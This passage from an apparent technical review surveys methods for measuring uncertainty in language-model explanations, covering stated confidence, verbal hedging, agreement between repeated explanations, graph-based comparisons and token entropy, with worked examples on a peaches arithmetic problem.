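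This is a clear improvement on writing 100% every time. But a model that knows the statistics of human lifespans can do well on such questions without being able to judge its own reasoning. Another of the question sets is closer to the task of judging an explanation. The researchers supplied answers, nearly half of them false, and asked the models how confident they were in each. The models tended to be overconfident here as well.

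*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) reports worse results for the stated confidence of 16 models on six tests covering arithmetic, commonsense, statistics, factual knowledge and programming. Average AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.54, so stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On one set of short factual questions, confidence and accuracy differed by 78 percentage points on average.

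Michael and colleagues, in contrast, found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since Wu and colleagues excluded models that reason at length from their main comparison. The prompts also differed. On multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues had the models reason and then give a probability for every option, which forces a model to consider the alternatives.

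In the medical study, Abouzahir and colleagues found a negative correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English. They don't make clear whether they calculated it across individual questions, groups of questions or whole models. If it was across models, the result could simply mean that weaker models state higher confidence.

The bunching seen in 2023 persists. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models' stated confidence in maths and programming answers clusters at the same few values for right and wrong answers, even in models that their developers had trained for calibration.

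### Hedging in words

A model can also express doubt with "probably" or "I am not sure". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to check whether such hedges match how much the model's outputs vary. They compare two quantities for each claim in a response. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the wording alone, which a second language model estimates. Confidence is the share of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. The score for the response is

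hedging score = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "Steven probably has 28 peaches", which sounds about 70% certain, and 18 of 20 repeated answers agree. The model's confidence is then 0.9, which differs by 0.2 from how certain the sentence sounds, so the score is 0.8. The researchers call this score faithfulness, but it doesn't measure what led the model to its answer or whether the answer is true. A model that answers 6 in all 20 runs gets a perfect score for writing "Steven has 6 peaches" without a hedge, even if the correct answer is different.

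To compare models, the researchers sort the responses into ten equal ranges of confidence and average the scores across the ranges. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5, because its score at each confidence level equals that confidence, and the levels from 0 to 1 average 0.5.

One study tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. When the models were only asked the questions, none of them hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When they were told to hedge if uncertain, they began to hedge, but often in the wrong places. Gemini Ultra then scored 0.70 on one set, GPT-4 scored 0.63 when also given some examples, and no other result was above 0.59.

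In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) later checked the scoring of decisiveness against people's ratings of 300 hedged answers. The original method's scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for a revised method. The exact scores from 2024 are therefore doubtful, but the main finding held under the revised method. Across ten datasets, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each dataset.

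Perhaps models use hedges consistently, but at different confidence levels than people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its answers agreed 90% of the time, a reader who knew this could still use the word to judge the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) examined this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each model, they calculated the average confidence of the sentences containing each hedge.

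These averages were fairly stable within one dataset but shifted between datasets. If a reader used GPT-5's averages from one dataset to interpret its hedges, the typical error would be 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on a different dataset. Different hedges also stood for nearly the same confidence, although confidence itself ranged widely.

A reader can learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it chooses. The models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but most of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When the researchers left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

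### Hedging inside a chain of thought

These studies used answers, usually short ones. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the steps of chains of thought. This is much closer to measuring uncertainty in an explanation, because a hedge can apply to a particular step. They judged how decisive each step sounded and compared that with three estimates of the model's confidence in the step. For one estimate, they had the model continue ten times from just before the step and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original.

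Chains of thought from reasoning models contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". To find out whether these reflect real doubt, the researchers compared two ordinary models with versions trained on two million long chains of thought. The table shows the results on graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from token probabilities. The hedging score here averages over only the range of confidence that a model uses, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

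| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Hedging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The training taught both models the style of careful reasoning and made them sound far less certain, but Llama's confidence rose slightly and Qwen's fell much less than its decisiveness did. A reader who takes "wait" as a sign of a weak step will therefore often be wrong.

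How well a model's wording matches its confidence depends heavily on the method used to estimate confidence. Across steps, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.16 when it was estimated from repeated continuations. The models may not have a single internal level of confidence that their wording could match.

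### Changing the description but not the situation

If a model's report about itself depends on its actual situation, changing only the description of that situation should not change the report. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests this by giving GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. With every action, the model also rated its own "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats the ratings purely as outputs and makes no claim that the models feel anything.

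In one condition, the models could use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and helping with "elevated processing strain". It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, the models had a tool that reported that the system was working normally. Each of these conditions had ten runs per model. The table shows the average change in the rating from one use of the tool to the model's next action.

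| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39) over all 283 uses of the reset tool, although the task was still impossible. GPT-5.1's ratings had little room to fall, since they averaged about 2 when it used the tool, and the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant for this model.

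Another 120 runs, for a total of 200, helped locate the cause. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings dropped by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. He also told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to ignore words such as "strain". Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Claude never used it under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

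According to Szeider, the models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, or the description may have changed something inside them, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and they then reported that change accurately. In either case, the rating doesn't indicate how the task is going.

The study did not measure stated confidence, and its design may have made a large effect more likely. The models rated strain on a scale that labels 4 as "moderate strain", and the tool's description offered help with strain. A model has a better basis for rating its confidence in an explanation than for rating strain, because it can check the explanation's steps.

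Still, Szeider cites work by Obadinma and Zhu in which adversarial prompts changed models' stated confidence independently of their accuracy. He recommends the same kind of test for confidence. A tester could insert the message "Calibration complete" after the explanation of the peaches problem and then ask the model how confident it is. If its stated confidence rises from 70% to 90%, it depends on something other than the explanation.

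### Better prompts and training

Liu and colleagues tried to improve hedging through prompts alone. Twelve strategies, such as giving examples or assigning the model a persona, raised the average hedging score by up to about 0.08, but none worked consistently across models and datasets. In their method, one language model writes instructions that tell another to reflect on its confidence before answering. This improved scores by up to 61%, and in 83% of comparisons human judges preferred the answers to those produced by a simple request to express uncertainty. But when Gani and colleagues gave reasoning models instructions of this type, accuracy rose and the hedging score hardly changed.

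Methods that try to make confidence match correctness don't necessarily improve hedging. When Liu and colleagues added two such methods to a simple request for hedges, scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Some of these scores are suspiciously low, because even the worst possible hedging would average 0.25 if confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The confidence values must therefore have filled only part of that range, which makes it hard to tell how much the hedging itself got worse.

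Training has worked better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how often the answers contradicted one another. They then inserted hedges from a fixed scale, such as "likely" for a confidence of 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and trained the model on its own hedged answers. The hedging scores of three open models rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the one model for which they report it.

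The results can read oddly, as when one trained model, asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.82 and 0.83 for two small models, on the version of the measure that Gani and colleagues use. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites the model's finished answers with more suitable hedges, without changing the model. This works best when the choice of hedge depends on how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly.

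Training a model to state its confidence more accurately requires a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. A standard method penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, always stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.30, while always stating 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible for a fixed confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model stated low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The paper argues that the model already had a usable signal of its uncertainty and that training taught it to use that signal when stating its confidence.

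A model that nearly always writes 95% or 100% gives training few lower numbers to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds an earlier stage, in which the model learns to use a wide range of confidences derived from its own repeated attempts. Both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers improved across 16 benchmarks. Another obstacle, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, is that the model samples its confidence as text, so training can only reward or penalise the number it wrote, not adjust it directly. The paper's alternative, CREDO, allows direct adjustment and had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared.

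A different approach is to remove phrases that inflate confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident, and that preventing the models from using certain phrases in their reasoning made their confidence more accurate. This suggests that stated confidence depends partly on how the reasoning is worded.

Methods that train a model to state its confidence as a number depend on knowing which answers are right, and we rarely know which explanations are right. A model rewarded for stating high confidence whenever its answer is correct would learn to state 99% confidence even in a false explanation, such as the rule about "fewer".

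## Comparing repeated explanations of the same question

A tester can also measure explanation uncertainty without relying on the model's reports about itself, by asking for the same explanation several times and checking how much the versions have in common. If the model gives much the same account of Jake's peaches every time, the agreement score is high. Uncertainty here means one minus the agreement score, although Tanneru and colleagues call the agreement itself uncertainty.

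The idea of comparing repeated explanations comes from work on answers. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives three mathematical versions of the common conjecture that consistent answers tend to be right. It reports support for them on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. Explanations are harder to compare than answers, mainly because it is hard to decide whether two explanations agree when they may make the same argument with different length, order and wording.

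### Two ways to get repeats

Tanneru and colleagues get repeated explanations by resampling and by paraphrasing. To resample, they give the model the same prompt five times at temperature 1. Only the random sampling differs between runs, so the results show how strongly the model's probabilities favour one explanation over others.

In the paraphrasing method, InstructGPT writes ten versions of the question with the same meaning, and the model under study explains its answer to each. If the explanation changes, it depended on wording that should not matter.

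How much this reveals depends on which words change. The published paraphrases of the peaches problem include "How many peaches does Steven possess?" and "What is the number of peaches Steven has?", which reword only the final question and leave "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven" unchanged. But "fewer" is the word most likely to mislead a model, and it appears in every version. A paraphrase that replaces it, such as "Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake", would better test whether the explanation depends on that word.

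Paraphrases that depart further from a question's original wording are more likely to change its meaning, in which case the explanation should change too. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) use fixed rules to limit this risk. A program replaces one word with a close synonym, reorders clauses, or translates the question into French and back. Two annotators checked a sample for changes of meaning, and their judgments agreed closely (kappa of 0.91).

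A paraphrased run usually involves new random draws as well as new wording, so a change in the explanation could come from either. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) remove the random draws by always taking the most likely token, then measure the share of paraphrases that yield the most common answer. For a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, this share averaged 23.8%, although some of the disagreement was over the format of the answer. Their method isn't available for current models that fix the temperature at 1. For those models, a tester can rerun both the original question and paraphrases of it, then check whether agreement is lower when the wording changes.

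*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models changed their answers less often when the question was reworded, but they still changed some. Models that wrote a long chain of thought first also changed their answers less often, though they still did so frequently.

### Comparing lists of words

Token importance explanations are the easier kind to compare. Tanneru and colleagues take the top k words of each list, with k = 3, and count those that appear in both lists at the same rank:

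token rank agreement = (number of words with the same rank in both top-k lists) / k

They compute this between the original list and each repeat, then average the results. An earlier workshop version of the paper also mentions plain token agreement, which ignores rank. The choice between the two measures matters a good deal, as some invented lists for the peaches problem show.

| Original list | Repeated list | Token rank agreement | Plain token agreement |
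|---|---|---|---|
| fewer, 11, 17 | fewer, 11, 17 | 1 | 1 |
| fewer, 11, 17 | 11, fewer, 17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| fewer, 11, 17 | Steven, fewer, 11 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the last row, a new word at the top pushes two words down one place each, so the rank agreement drops to zero even though the lists share two of their three words. A pupil who wanted to know which words to look at would still find the lists rather similar.

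*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) uses Kendall's tau, a less strict measure than rank agreement. Tau is the share of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If the last word in a list of ten moves to the front, no word keeps its rank, so rank agreement over all ten is 0. But 36 of the 45 pairs keep their order, so tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. The paper studies models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. It keeps the question the same but varies the instructions, for example by adding worked examples or asking for a chain of thought, and finds that explanations of the same prediction often disagree.

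All of these measures treat different words as different reasons. If the original list includes "have" and the paraphrased question uses "possess", the lists can't match on that word, however stable the model's reasoning is. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They asked current Claude, GPT and Gemini models to recommend a financial adviser to a client and to rate the risk of a prompt, naming the three features that most influenced each decision. They then repeated the query and measured the fraction of the three positions that had changed, which is one minus the token rank agreement.

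| Task | Agreement, features named freely | Agreement, features chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an adviser | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Rating the risk of a prompt | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Most of the variation in the freely named features came from different names for the same feature, so measuring uncertainty from them would have made it seem that the models had almost no idea why they chose one adviser over another. The disagreement that remains after accounting for naming, about a quarter of the positions, is a better estimate of how much the explanations vary, but it doesn't measure whether they are faithful. In 57.6% of the adviser recommendations, changing some feature the model had left out altered its choice more often than changing the weakest of the three features it had named.

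### Comparing chains of thought

For chains of thought, Tanneru and colleagues compare the steps. An entailment model decides whether two steps match, which requires each to follow from the other. Write E(a, b) = 1 if steps a and b match and 0 if they don't. For two chains A and B with N_A and N_B steps, the agreement is

CoTA(A, B) = [ Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) ] / (N_A + N_B)

The first sum counts the steps of A that have a match anywhere in B, and the second counts the steps of B that have a match anywhere in A. CoTA is therefore the share of the steps in both chains combined that have a match in the other chain.

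Suppose the original chain for the peaches problem has three steps:

1. Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven.
2. Jake has 17 peaches.
3. Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches.

One repeat has two steps, "Jake has 17 peaches" and "Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches." Both match steps of the original, and only the original's step 1 has no match. Four of the five steps across the two explanations match, so the agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. Another repeat has the steps "Jake has 17 peaches" and "Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches." Only the statement that Jake has 17 matches, once in each explanation, so the agreement is 2/5 = 0.4. With these two repeats, the average agreement is 0.6 and the uncertainty of the original explanation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

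Those scores look sensible, but the formula weights every step equally. Suppose a third repeat restates both facts from the question, as the original does, and then subtracts. The two chains have six steps in total and four of them match, so the agreement is 0.67, even though the chains disagree on the only step that involved reasoning. Models that often restate the question will therefore seem more certain than models that don't.

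A fourth repeat might put the whole argument in one sentence: "Jake's 17 peaches are 11 fewer than Steven's, so Steven has 28." That sentence entails the original's steps, but no single step of the original entails all of it. Since a match requires entailment in both directions, none of the four steps matches and the agreement is 0. The formula would therefore give a chain with the wrong arithmetic a much higher agreement score than this correct one. Splitting explanations into steps of similar size before comparing them would help.

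The choice of entailment model seems to matter less. Tanneru and colleagues tried five on the maths problems and got nearly identical distributions of scores, although the models could still share a weakness, such as missing the difference between two sums.

The researchers also varied the number of repeats. Average agreement levelled off as they added paraphrases and hardly changed with the number of resampled explanations, so they consider ten paraphrases and five resampled explanations enough. That is reasonable for an average over 100 questions, where errors on individual questions largely cancel out, but a user cares about the score for one explanation. If each repeat has a 70% chance of agreeing completely with the original and a 30% chance of not agreeing at all, the true agreement is 0.7, but a score based on five repeats will typically be off by about 0.2, and one based on ten by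 about 0.14. Şenol and colleagues use only three runs, which they say are enough to detect substantial instability but not to measure it precisely.

### Agreement and right answers

Agreement can be perfect even when the explanation is wrong. If every run of the peaches problem produces the steps "Jake has 17 peaches" and "Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches", every step matches, so agreement is 1 and uncertainty is 0.

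Flouro and Chadwick provide a real case, although it concerns answers rather than explanations. They asked their small model for the largest planet in ten different ways. It named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and its most common answer came up only twice. After they removed about a third of its parameters and retrained it, it answered "the sun" six times out of ten. Its consistency score rose from 0.2 to 0.6, even though its most common answer was now wrong.

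Agreement could still be useful if right answers usually came with more stable explanations. Tanneru and colleagues compared agreement for right and wrong answers in 20 tests. The table gives the t-statistic for each test, which is the average agreement for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, divided by the standard error of that difference. With 100 questions, a value above about 1.98 or below about −1.98 is significant at the 5% level.

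| Dataset | GPT-3.5, paraphrased | GPT-3.5, resampled | InstructGPT, paraphrased | InstructGPT, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | −0.10 | 0.74 | 1.57 | 3.24 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 1.79 | 1.23 | 2.64 | 0.77 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 1.30 | 1.79 | 3.76 | 5.18 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | −0.28 | −0.98 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Sports Understanding (commonsense) | 1.39 | 1.09 | −0.85 | 0.70 |

Of the ten tests for each model, four are significant for InstructGPT and none for GPT-3.5. With 20 tests, chance would produce about one significant result on average. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 leaves three significant results, all for InstructGPT on GSM8K and ASDiv, so the effect is probably real for that model on maths problems. On StrategyQA, all four differences are slightly in the opposite direction, so they don't support the idea that stability indicates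 a right answer there.

A statistically significant difference in average scores can also be of little use for judging a single explanation. The t-statistics can be converted into rough AUROC values, where 0.5 means the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. If half the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve, the median t-statistic of about 1.16 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57, and the largest, 5.18, to about 0.77. The true values depend on how many answers were right, but most of these scores would have been poor guides to which answers to trust.

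Part of the effect may also come from the answers rather than the reasoning. The last step of a chain usually contains the answer, so two chains with different answers can't match there. Suppose a model reaches the right answer, 28, in eight runs out of ten and 6 in the other two. An original explanation that ends in 28 will match the last step of most repeats, and one that ends in 6 will not. Right answers would then have higher agreement scores even if the rest of the reasoning varied just as much in both cases. Counting how often each answer appears would predict which answers are right about as well and take less computation.

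Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use repeated explanations to estimate answer uncertainty on purpose. They sample several explanations and ask the model how likely it is that each one follows from the question. They then add each explanation to the question and read off the model's probability for each possible answer. The confidence in an answer a is the average over the explanations, weighted by how well each fits the question:

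confidence(a) = Σₙ wₙ · p(a | question, explanation n) / Σₙ wₙ

For example, suppose three explanations of the peaches problem use addition and have weights of 0.9, while two use subtraction and have weights of 0.3. The model gives 28 a probability of 0.98 after reading any of the addition explanations and 0.05 after reading either of the others. The unweighted average of these probabilities is 0.61, and the weighted average is 0.81. The weights are meant to discount explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which can lead to a confident answer without explaining anything. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the method separated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's right answers from their wrong ones better on average than simpler methods did. But it would not help with a model that always subtracts if the model also rated subtraction as following from the question. The method also scores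 only the answer, so a reader can't use the score to decide which of the five explanations to believe.

### Comparing whole explanations

Da and colleagues compare their method with two that don't split explanations into steps. The embedding variant converts each explanation into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, and the distance between two explanations is the distance between their embeddings. The entailment variant uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that one whole explanation follows from another, and the distance is one minus that probability.

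Both variants can handle the peaches explanation that puts everything in one sentence, because neither requires a counterpart for each step. But they can miss a large difference in meaning when the difference in wording is small. "Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches" and "Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches" share a subject and most of their words. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn that embeddings can place contradictory claims close together. They prefer checking whether each claim entails the other, which can distinguish a contradiction from a paraphrase.

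### Turning explanations into graphs

Da and colleagues argue that a list of steps also misses the structure of an explanation. In the peaches problem, the conclusion depends on both "Jake has 17 peaches" and "Steven has 11 more than Jake", which don't depend on each other. Their method represents these dependencies as a graph, which it builds in three stages.

1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, such as "How many peaches does Jake have?" and "How many more does Steven have?"
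2. The model answers each sub-question separately and briefly.
3. The model reads some worked examples and links the answers into a graph that runs from the original question to the final result. The answers are the nodes, and the sub-questions are the edges that connect them.

The researchers repeat this to get ten graphs per question. They then calculate an edit distance for each pair of graphs, which is the lowest total penalty for turning one into the other. The penalty for replacing a node with one from the other graph is one minus the similarity of their embeddings, so replacing a sentence with a paraphrase adds little to the distance. The penalty for deleting a node is one minus its average similarity to the rest of its own graph, so deleting a redundant node adds less than deleting a distinctive one. The same rules apply to edges, and a standard matching algorithm finds which parts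 of the two graphs to pair up.

Suppose one graph for the peaches problem has nodes for Jake's 17 peaches, Steven's 11 extra peaches and the total of 28, and another graph leaves out the 11 extra peaches. If the two shared nodes are worded slightly differently, replacing them might add 0.02 and 0.05 to the distance between the graphs. If the missing node has an average similarity of 0.7 to the others, deleting it adds 0.3. Ignoring the edges, the distance is 0.37. But the formula in the paper's appendix counts only the unmatched parts of the first graph, so starting from the smaller graph gives a distance of only 0.07. The distance should not depend on which explanation comes first, and averaging the two directions would fix this.

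Because the method relies on embeddings, it can also treat different calculations as nearly the same. If "17 + 11 = 28" and "17 − 11 = 6" have a similarity of 0.95, the penalty for replacing one with the other is only 0.05, a sixth of the penalty for leaving out a harmless intermediate step.

A more basic concern is that variation in the graphs may come from the extra tasks used to build them. Da and colleagues have the model produce sub-questions, answers and links, whereas Tanneru and colleagues compare explanations that the model writes along with its answer. Some models couldn't do the extra tasks reliably. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 failed most often to build a graph that led from the question to a result, and all the models failed most often on geography questions. The instructions may have contributed to these failures, because their worked example contradicts itself. It asks which season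 it is in Canada if it is summer in Australia, establishes that opposite hemispheres have opposite seasons, and then concludes that it is summer in Canada.

Unlike the other methods, the graphs also provide a redundancy rate, which is the share of nodes that lie on no path from the question to the result. If a graph for the peaches problem has five nodes, and one of them states that peaches are a fruit and leads to no other node, the rate is 0.2. GPT-4o mini had a high rate, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had a relatively low one. The rate is useful for finding padding, but it doesn't measure uncertainty, because a model could add the same irrelevant fact to every explanation.

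### When total disagreement looks like certainty

Da and colleagues put the edit distances into a table with one row and one column for each explanation, and use the variance of its entries (their average squared difference from the mean) as the question's uncertainty. Variance measures how unequal the distances are rather than how large, but Da and colleagues describe a high variance as a sign that the explanations differ greatly from one another.

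Three explanations are enough to show the problem. Suppose every pair is 0.6 apart, so no two explanations agree. The table has nine entries. Six are 0.6, and the three on the diagonal are 0, because each explanation is at distance 0 from itself. The mean is 0.4, and the variance is

(6 × 0.6²)/9 − 0.4² = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08

Now suppose that two explanations are identical and the third is 0.6 away from both. Four entries are 0.6 and five are 0, so the mean is 0.267 and the variance is

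(4 × 0.6²)/9 − 0.267² = 0.16 − 0.071 = 0.089

The method gives a lower uncertainty score when all three explanations disagree than when two of them are the same. Leaving out the diagonal of the distance matrix, which holds each explanation's distance to itself, makes this error larger. When all three disagree, the remaining distances are all equal, so the variance is 0, the same score that three identical explanations get.

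The error is larger with the ten explanations that the researchers use. The table compares the variance with the plain average distance between different explanations.

| Ten explanations | Average distance | Variance of the full table |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 |
| Nine identical, one 0.6 away | 0.12 | 0.053 |
| Two groups of five, 0.6 apart | 0.33 | 0.090 |
| All 0.6 apart | 0.60 | 0.032 |

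When a model gives several explanations for the same question, the average similarity between pairs of explanations is a better guide to its uncertainty than the variance of those similarities. If a model gives ten different explanations, all the pairs have low similarity, so the variance is low. Judged by variance, that model would be less uncertain than one that gives the same explanation nine times out of ten. The average ranks the two models correctly. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares repeated answers by embedding or entailment, finds the average similarity over all pairs to be a simple and effective measure of consistency.

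The embedding and entailment variants in the study by Da and colleagues use the same variance step, so their scores have the same flaw. The flaw may have little effect when most explanations are similar and a few differ, since variance and average then rise together. It matters most for the questions on which a model is least consistent, which are the most important ones for an uncertainty measure to detect. The researchers judge all these methods by how well the scores correlate with early answering, a test of faithfulness, so their results don't show whether the scores can separate right explanations from wrong ones.

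### Newer measures of consistency

In recent work, Şenol and colleagues score the stability of a model's reasoning separately from the stability of its answers, using three runs per question at temperature 0.7. Across seven models and four sets of questions, the stability of the chain of thought was moderately correlated with several of the answer-based measures, so measuring one kind of stability doesn't replace measuring the other. A third score, for whether neighbouring steps contradict each other, had no significant correlation with any of the other measures. An agreement score alone would not reveal that a repeatable chain of thought is incoherent.

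Shukla and colleagues compare only the explanations that reach the most common answer. If 12 of 16 runs of the peaches problem give 28, they leave out the other four and check whether the 12 give the same reasons. This removes the effect of answer agreement described above. It also reverses the usual purpose of the comparison, since they are looking for problems in runs whose answers agree.

They also compare steps differently. They average the entailment probabilities in the two directions without rounding them to 0 or 1, and they match steps only in order. Each matched pair adds a penalty of 1 minus its average probability, and each unmatched step adds a penalty of 1. They divide the total by the number of steps in the longer chain. In the earlier example of a three-step original and a correct two-step repeat, if the entailment model gives 0.96 in both directions for each of the two matching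 pairs, the result is (0.04 + 0.04 + 1)/3 = 0.36. The agreement is therefore 0.64, compared with 0.8 by the formula of Tanneru and colleagues.

Requiring steps to match in order makes sense for a proof, where a conclusion shouldn't come before its reasons, but it is too strict for facts that could come in either order. If a repeat says that Jake has 17 peaches before it says that he has 11 fewer than Steven, the method can match only one of these two steps, and the agreement drops to about a third. Tanneru and colleagues ignore order, so their formula would give this repeat a perfect score.

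A model that always subtracts would still get a perfect stability score. Shukla and colleagues therefore combine stability with three other scores: whether each step is valid, whether the chain supports the answer, and how often the answers agree. They raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, so high scores can't fully offset a very low one. Suppose a checking model marks the subtraction as a mistake and gives validity a score of 0.1, while the other three scores are 1. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.1^0.25 = 0.56, or 56 out of 100, whereas an ordinary average would be 78. Even 56 seems too high for an explanation that is certainly wrong, so the usefulness of the score depends heavily on the weights and on where a user sets the threshold for rejecting an explanation. The paper describes a plan to test the score on maths problems but has no results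 yet.

Other models can also help catch an error that one model always makes. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) gives other models a chain of thought written by one model and checks whether it leads them to the same answer. If they read that Jake has 11 fewer peaches and that Steven therefore has 6, some may notice the mistake and answer 28. But they may also follow the chain or misread the question in the same way. Agreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement within one model only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

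### What the repeats cost

Tanneru and colleagues' paraphrasing method takes 12 calls to a large model to score one explanation: one for the original, one to write the paraphrases and ten for the repeats. Resampling takes six. The entailment model then compares every step of each repeat with every step of the original, in both directions. If the original and each of ten repeats have three steps, that makes 180 comparisons. These take little compute because entailment models are small.

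The graph method takes several times as much computation. With four sub-questions, each graph takes one model call to list them, four to answer them and one to link the answers, so ten graphs take 60 calls. The number of pairs to compare also grows roughly with the square of the number of graphs, from 45 pairs for 10 graphs to 190 for 20. Shukla and colleagues estimate that their full score would use 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a single response. They intend it for expert review and auditing datasets, and propose a version that takes less computation but still needs at least seven calls.

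According to *SELFDOUBT* (2026), repeated sampling takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single response, which is especially prohibitive for reasoning models because they may already use thousands of tokens per response. This may be acceptable to a developer who is choosing a model or checking a sample of its explanations, but probably not to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

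Some of the computation is avoidable if the aim is only to judge the answer. *TrAC* (2026) has the model write one chain of thought, then asks it to answer again from that chain to check whether it gives the same answer. After training on examples whose answers are known to be right or wrong, the method combines this check with the token probabilities from the original chain. Across five sets of questions and three families of models, this worked better than sampling eight full chains and comparing their answers. But because the method uses only one chain, it doesn't measure how much the explanation itself would vary.

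## Measuring uncertainty from token probabilities inside one explanation

Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities directly can use them to score the uncertainty in a single chain of thought. This is faster than learning about those probabilities indirectly by comparing repeated explanations.

### From tokens to steps

The usual starting point is predictive entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, average it over the tokens in a step and then calculate how much the average has fallen since the previous step:

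Hₜ = (sum of the entropies of the tokens in step t) / (number of tokens in step t)

ΔHₜ = Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ

The table applies this to a short chain for the peaches problem. The probabilities are invented, each word, number or symbol counts as one token, and every token not mentioned has a probability of 1.

| Step | Where the model had alternatives | Entropy there | Average over the step |
|---|---|---|---|
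| 1. Jake has 17 peaches | "Jake", "Steven", "We" and "The", 0.25 each | 2 bits | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 2. He has 11 fewer than Steven | "He" and "Jake", 0.5 each | 1 bit | 1/6 = 0.17 |
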